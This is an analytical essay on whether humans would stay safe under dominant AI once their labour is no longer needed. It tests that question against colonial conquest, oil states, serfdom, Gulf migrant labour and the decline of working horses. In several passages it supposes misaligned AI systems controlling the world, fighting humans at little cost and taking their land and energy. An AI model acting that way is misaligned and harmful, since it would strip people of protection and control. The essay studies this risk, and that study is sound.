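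The Herero and the Nama lived in what is now Namibia. After the Herero rose against German rule in 1904, General Lothar von Trotha drove them into a desert, cut them off from water and ordered his men to shoot any who returned. Many survivors, and many Nama, later died in prison camps. Chancellor Bülow objected that the order was un-Christian and would damage Germany's reputation, and Berlin withdrew it after about two months. Sympathy and shame restrained the powerful here, but too late to save most of the Herero.

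These cases are among the most extreme in colonial history, so they do not show what usually happened. In 1900, Britain ruled nearly 300 million people in India with fewer than 200,000 British residents. Famines killed millions of Indians under British rule, but the population grew. The British in India wanted revenue and trade, and had no plan to replace the inhabitants with settlers. The contrast suggests that what the stronger side wants matters a great deal, though it does not show whether a ruler's need for labour reliably prevents killing.

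### When settlers bargained and when they fought

Settlers in North America took some land by force, but they also bought a lot of it. In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney try to explain why they did one or the other. In their account, each side compares what it would lose by fighting with what it would give up in a deal. Early on, settlers were few and Native Americans could fight about as well as they could, so both sides usually had less to lose by negotiating. As settlers gained in numbers and weapons, they had less to lose by fighting, and battles replaced treaties.

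It also mattered who fought and who funded the fighting. Early settlers had to risk their own lives in local militias. Once the United States had a large standing army, soldiers took most of the risk and taxpayers covered most of the expense, while the settlers got the land.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a valley is worth 100 to some settlers and its inhabitants would sell it for 30. If the settlers have to bear the full cost of fighting, which is 60, they gain 40 by fighting and 70 by buying, so they buy. If an army bears 50 of that cost, they gain 90 by fighting, so they call in the army. The country as a whole is worse off, because it spends 60 to take land it could have bought for 30.

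The settlers' values stayed roughly the same throughout, and many of them believed in property rights, but over time they risked less by ignoring other people's. This is a reason to doubt that AI systems would keep respecting human property out of habit. The trade that Salib and Goldstein recommend could end in the same way once AI systems could fight without losing much.

Anderson and McChesney's account also suggests a remedy. An AI system that had to attack humans using only its own machines and energy would be less likely to do so than one that could draw on others'. Rival AI systems might therefore protect humans simply by refusing to supply each other's wars.

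### Wild mammals and livestock

Humans have treated species they had a use for very differently from those they didn't. The world's livestock mammals now weigh about 630 million tonnes, humans about 390 million, and wild mammals about 60 million, of which about 20 million live on land. Wild mammals declined mostly because people hunted them or turned their habitat into farms, and seldom because anyone wanted them to die out. Cattle and pigs are in no danger of extinction, but many spend short lives in cramped sheds, and people decide when they die. Useful animals can also stop being useful, as horses and mules did in the United States when tractors and cars replaced them. Their number fell from about 26 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960.

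### Which comparison fits humans under dominant AI

Humans under dominant AI would differ from wild mammals and livestock in that they could talk, make contracts and own things. They would also have helped to design the stronger party, which no animal or colonised people ever did. Even so, if AI systems controlled the world, did not need human work and wanted the land and energy that people use, the peoples in the table would be the closest match for humanity's position. Each of those peoples as a whole faced a stronger group, as humanity would, and hardly anyone outside was willing and able to protect them.

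European settlers differ from AI systems in ways that could make AI either more or less dangerous. Settlers were human, and some of them protested, married into the peoples they were displacing or worked to protect them. An AI system might have less sympathy, or much more if its training went well. Settlers also brought diseases to which the inhabitants had little resistance, whereas AI systems would spread disease only if they chose to.

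People who raise the objection usually imagine AI systems joining an existing economy one by one, under laws that already protect everyone. They think of the schoolteacher, or of Luxembourg since 1945. People who defend the loss-of-control argument imagine a new group with its own aims and an overwhelming advantage, so they think of Tasmania or of wild animals. Both sides can find many real cases, but each has already assumed something about what AI systems will want and who could stop them. Neither can show that its assumption is right by adding more cases.

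## Whether rulers treat people better when they need their work

Hand-picked cases cannot settle the disagreement, but social scientists have compared many countries and villages where rulers needed people's work to different degrees. If the labour reply is right, people should fare worse where a government can fund itself from oil or fight without a large army, and better where workers are scarce.

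### Mass killing and the value of workers

*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models mass killing as something a group may do for profit. The model predicts that such killings are most likely in polarised countries where natural resources bring in a lot of money, institutions limit how groups can divide that money, and workers produce little.

Suppose that a country has two equally large groups, which have to split €10 billion of oil money evenly each year. If the ruling group killed the other one, it would gain another €5 billion a year but lose whatever it earns from the other group's work. If that work brings it €8 billion a year, the killing would leave it €3 billion a year poorer, but if the work brings it only €1 billion, the killing would leave it €4 billion a year richer. A superintelligence would make the same comparison between taxing people and clearing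 them off their land.

The three economists tested the model on data about countries and ethnic groups, and report that the results confirm the role of oil, gas, diamonds and the other main factors. This is the strongest statistical support for the labour reply because it concerns people's lives, not just their votes.

But it is hard to separate the effect of workers' value from the effects of other conditions that accompany it. Countries where workers produce little are poor, and poor countries often have weak courts and unstable governments too. Oil may also lead to killing through war. The political scientist Michael Ross reviews the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) and finds that petroleum is associated with the outbreak of violent conflict in some low- and middle-income countries. Armies in those conflicts may kill civilians for reasons unrelated to how much the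 civilians produce.

Some rulers have killed people whose labour they needed. Nazi Germany was so short of workers during the Second World War that it forced millions of foreigners to work there, yet it kept murdering Jews who could have worked. Needing people's labour gives a ruler a reason to keep them alive, but a ruler who hates them may decide that killing them is worth losing their work.

### Oil money and the vote

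A government with oil can keep taxes low and pay its supporters, so it has less reason to bargain with taxpayers. Ross finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that earlier studies mostly compared different countries over short periods. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in much more than oil, so comparing them shows little about the effect of oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, with data going back to 1800, to see whether it became less democratic as it relied more on resources. They found no general tendency for this to happen. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they judged that 45 had benefited politically or been unaffected.

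Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that the link between oil and democratization depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 of oil per person a year, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500.

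They attribute the change to who received the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil produced outside the West. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them, mostly in the 1970s. So for about 175 of the years Haber and Menaldo studied, governments mostly lacked the income that is supposed to free them from relying on taxpayers.

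Andersen and Ross also object that the count of 45 countries leaves out a comparison with countries that lack oil. Most oil states became somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil moved further in that direction, so oil may still have slowed progress toward democracy.

Their own result has a weakness too. Many of the countries that became democratic after 1980 were in Latin America and eastern Europe, while many of the richest oil producers were monarchies around the Persian Gulf. Following each country over time removes the effect of its lasting features, but not the effect of an event like the Soviet collapse, which changed some regions much more than others. Oil probably hinders democracy, but by less than the simple comparison of rates suggests.

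The timing fits the labour reply well. People's political prospects worsened when their governments got the oil money, often decades after oil was discovered. By analogy, AI might do little harm to democracy while governments still have to raise most of their money from ordinary taxpayers, even if AI companies are already very profitable.

But these studies measure democracy, and a government can deny people the vote without letting them starve. Rulers of oil-rich states also spend a lot to buy support, which they would not do if they no longer needed it.

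### Armies, votes and taxes

Before the late eighteenth century, European rulers relied heavily on mercenaries. Once they began to conscript ordinary men, they needed those men to be willing to fight. The economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that governments responded by taking less from the population and providing more public services (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars*, 2017). Governments also tried to make people more alike, for example through a common language, so that a farmer in one province would fight for another.

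That paper is mainly a theoretical model, but the history of taxes and votes gives it some support. The top US income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that mass mobilisation for war did more than the spread of the vote to make governments tax the rich. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men, and to most women over 30, in 1918.

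However, a state's need for soldiers was neither necessary nor sufficient for political rights. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without wanting them in its army. Switzerland conscripted its men for generations but did not let women vote in national elections until 1971. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet most of those in the South could not vote until the 1960s. Hitler and Stalin raised some of the largest armies in history and gave their soldiers no say in government.

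Technology may already have ended governments' need for mass armies. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Scheve and Stasavage, with Massimiliano Onorato, studied the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that armies grew very large once railways could move and supply them, and that large armies became less useful once weapons could hit distant targets precisely. They found little evidence that the French Revolution was the turning point. It is hard to be sure that technology was the cause, because the study covers only thirteen countries, many of which fought each other and copied each other's methods.

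If rulers treat people better when they need them as soldiers, that treatment might worsen once governments stop needing mass armies. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took away anyone's vote as a result. The top American income tax rate fell from 70% in 1973 to 28% in 1988, as a theory based on conscription might predict, but there were many other reasons for tax cuts. Both governments also still needed workers, taxpayers and professional soldiers, so they had lost only one of their reasons to please the public.

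### When scarce workers lose their freedom

The Black Death reached England in 1348 and killed between a third and a half of the population. Landowners competed for the surviving workers, wages rose despite laws against it, and serfdom largely disappeared over the next century or so. This looks like clear support for the labour reply, since people gained freedom when the powerful needed them more.

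In eastern Europe, though, lords eventually responded to a shortage of workers by tying peasants to the land. The economist Evsey Domar's *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) explains why they might do this. Where good land is plentiful, a peasant can live well on his own farm, so he will work for a landowner only if he is paid at least as much as he could make there, which leaves nothing for the landowner. A country can therefore have any two of free land, free peasants and a class of landowners who live without working, but not all three.

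Russia's government needed landowners as soldiers but could not afford to pay them, so it wanted them to be able to live without working. Its conquests in the sixteenth century opened up new land and drew peasants away from the centre. Because the government and the landowners needed the peasants' labour so badly, the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move, and by the middle of the seventeenth century they were serfs.

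Domar's account of how slavery ends is just as much of a problem for the labour reply. He writes that slaves in a crowded country "become free provided they stay poor". Suppose a free worker produces 100, a slave produces 70, and a slave costs 20 to keep. If free workers earn 60, an owner who replaces a slave with a free worker gains 30 in output but pays 40 more, so he keeps the slave. If the population grows until free workers earn only 25, he gains 30 and pays just 5 more, so he frees the slave.

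He admitted that his theory did little to explain England, where workers became scarce and serfdom did not return. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, try to explain both outcomes with one model, in which an employer uses force to make refusing a job worse for a worker. Suppose a serf could earn 10 in a nearby town. If the lord's guards can do him harm worth 6 when he tries to leave, leaving is worth only 4, and the lord can keep him by offering little more than that.

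In this model, a shortage of workers has two opposite effects on coercion. It raises the price of grain, which makes serfs' work more valuable and gives lords a reason to pay for more guards. But it may also raise wages in the towns, which gives serfs a better alternative and leads lords to use less force. Coercion increases only if the first effect is larger. Towns in western Europe were bigger and freer than those in the east, so western serfs may have had better alternatives.

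The model also implies that workers are worse off with a more productive employer, because such an employer wants more effort from them and so gains more by using force. Being more valuable to the powerful can therefore make people worse off if they cannot leave.

Newer studies support Domar, at least where peasants had few alternatives. Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, collected thousands of Estonian contracts that set out how many days serfs had to work for their lords. Plague killed more than half of Estonia's population in 1710–1712, but some manors lost everyone while others lost nobody. Within a county, Raster could not predict these losses from things like roads or soil, so the plague resembles an experiment.

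Lords demanded more work where more people had died. In 1732, two to four households together owed an average of about 27 days of work a week for every six hectares or so of land. Raster's simpler estimate is that the shortage of workers added about 1.5 days a week at a manor with average losses. When he used recorded plague deaths to isolate the effect, his estimate was about 3 days, but this is very uncertain, and the true effect could plausibly be close to zero or twice as large. The plague also does not explain most of the differences between manors.

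*Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021) found a similar pattern in 5,199 Bohemian villages in 1757. Where households had 10% more land, lords took up to 4% more forced labour from people. The increase was over 5% in nearly all villages when the measure included work done by the households' animals. Land per household might have reflected other things that affected forced labour, so the researchers based their estimates on how much land households would normally have had a century earlier.

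Their study covers one country, where the law already gave lords power over serfs, so it cannot explain why such laws existed there and not in England. It also casts some doubt on the idea that towns offered serfs a refuge, since villages near more or larger towns did not generally owe less forced labour. This may be because Bohemian towns kept serfs out of many trades.

These studies count days of forced labour, and a lord who needed labour at least had a reason to keep his serfs alive. Even that reason is weak when workers are cheap to replace, because whoever needs them can maintain the supply without protecting each one. Sugar planters in Jamaica needed enslaved workers badly, but for much of the eighteenth century they found it cheaper to buy more people than to let those they already held live long enough to raise children.

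The kind of work matters too. Bohemian lords used forced labour for simple tasks that they could easily check and hired people for tasks that required care. If AI systems take over office work before physical work, as Drago and Laine expect, the jobs left for people might be easy to check. AI could also make it much cheaper to watch workers and catch those who leave. For a time, the powerful might then still need people's work but gain more by forcing them to do it than by paying them well.

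### Gulf citizens and the migrants who work for them

The oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf are a hard case for the labour reply, because they treat people whose work they need worse than people whose work they don't. Citizens make up little more than a tenth of Qatar's population, and migrants do nearly all the work. Citizens get free schooling and medical care, and many have comfortable government jobs that exist partly to share out the oil money. Under the *kafala* sponsorship system, a migrant's right to live in the country has depended on a particular employer. Several Gulf governments have relaxed these rules since 2020, but migrants still have few ways to bargain.

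Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model helps explain the migrants' position. A Nepali builder who has borrowed money to reach Qatar cannot simply take a better job at home. Qatar depends on migrants as a group but hardly on him, and if he complains, his employer may be able to have him deported and hire someone else. Some employers also keep workers' passports, which is a form of coercion in the model.

Gulf citizens have other protections. Their rulers come from large families that have married into many other citizen families, and they claim to rule on their people's behalf. The rulers also fear revolt. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of extra spending on wages, housing and other benefits. The richest states have so few citizens that keeping them comfortable costs only part of the oil money.

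Where these protections are weaker, people have fared worse. In Bahrain, a Sunni royal family rules a mostly Shia population and recruits many of its police from abroad. In 2011 it crushed large protests with help from Saudi troops. Governments can also exclude people from their generosity. Kuwait has about 100,000 stateless residents, many from families that have lived there for generations, and has denied them much of what citizens receive. Since 2024 it has also taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people.

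If a few people owned the AI systems that did all the work, everyone else might live like Gulf citizens, as long as the owners cared about or feared them. Misaligned AI systems in control of the world might neither care about people nor fear them.

The comparison is more hopeful if humans are the citizens and AI systems are the migrants. Migrants outnumber Qataris many times over and run much of the economy, but they have not taken over the country. However, they come from many countries, most hope to go home, and Qataris control the police and the army. The comparison therefore suits a world in which humans still control both.

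### What Norway's oil shows

Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names Norway and Botswana as countries that have done well despite great natural wealth. When Norway discovered its large oil fields in 1969, all its adults had been able to vote for more than fifty years, so they could punish a party that wasted the money. Governments have put most of the oil money into a publicly owned fund and aim to spend only about 3% of its value each year.

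Norway is a weaker objection to the labour reply than it first appears. Its government relies on oil much less than Kuwait's, which gets about 90% of its revenue from oil. Norway still taxes its people heavily and needs them to work, so its record isn't evidence of how it would treat people it did not need. Norway also doesn't contradict Andersen and Ross, because their result concerns whether dictatorships become democratic, and Norway was already a democracy.

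Democracies do not always survive oil wealth. Venezuela had held competitive elections for four decades when Hugo Chávez took office in 1999. He and his successor then dismantled its democracy, using oil money to win support while prices were high. Earlier economic decline and corruption had already discredited the old parties, so oil is only part of the explanation.

Norway gives some reason to hope that established democracies could share the profits of AI fairly. That hope is weaker if AI systems replace the people who now staff the courts, ministries and police.

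### Horses after the tractor

Working horses lost almost all their economic value, which has not yet happened to any large human population. The figures below are approximate and cover U.S. farms.

| Year | Horses and mules | Tractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 26 million | 0.25 million |
| 1930 | 19 million | 0.9 million |
| 1940 | 14 million | 1.6 million |
| 1950 | 8 million | 3.4 million |
| 1960 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

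The number of horses and mules fell by about 5% a year. A horse can live for 25 years or more, so farmers could have brought about the whole decline by breeding fewer foals, but they also sent many animals to slaughter, some for pet food. Cost was a large part of the reason. Around 1915, horses and mules ate the crops from about a quarter of American cropland, and a farmer with a tractor could use that land to grow something to sell.

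The United States now has between six and seven million horses, including those that do not live on farms. Most are kept for riding, sport and company. Because people like horses, they have done fairly well since their work stopped being needed, although there are far fewer of them than there were before.

Humans differ from horses in ways that should help them. They can own land, vote, strike and foresee being replaced by machines, and nobody else decides how many children they have. But horses had owners who could become fond of them, an advantage humans might lack. The comparison is most useful as a reminder that a population can shrink by nine tenths without anyone intending to destroy it.

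### How much of people's safety depends on their work

The need for people's work probably explains much of why governments provide schools and share power, but less of why they do not kill or abandon people. Gulf citizens are the best evidence that people can be safe and comfortable when their rulers hardly need their labour. There is good evidence from Estonian serfs that being needed is not enough to make people free. Being needed helps people most when they can also leave, refuse or fight back.

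These cases could lead someone to underestimate what would happen if rulers everywhere stopped needing people's work, because in nearly all of them, people who lost one kind of protection kept another. Suppose people have two protections that each fail independently one time in ten, and they are harmed only if both fail. Their risk is then 1%. Removing either protection raises the risk to 10%, so a researcher studying people with only one would find most of them safe. Removing both raises it to 100%. Gulf citizens have lost much of their value as workers but kept their ties to their rulers, whereas people under misaligned AI could lose both.
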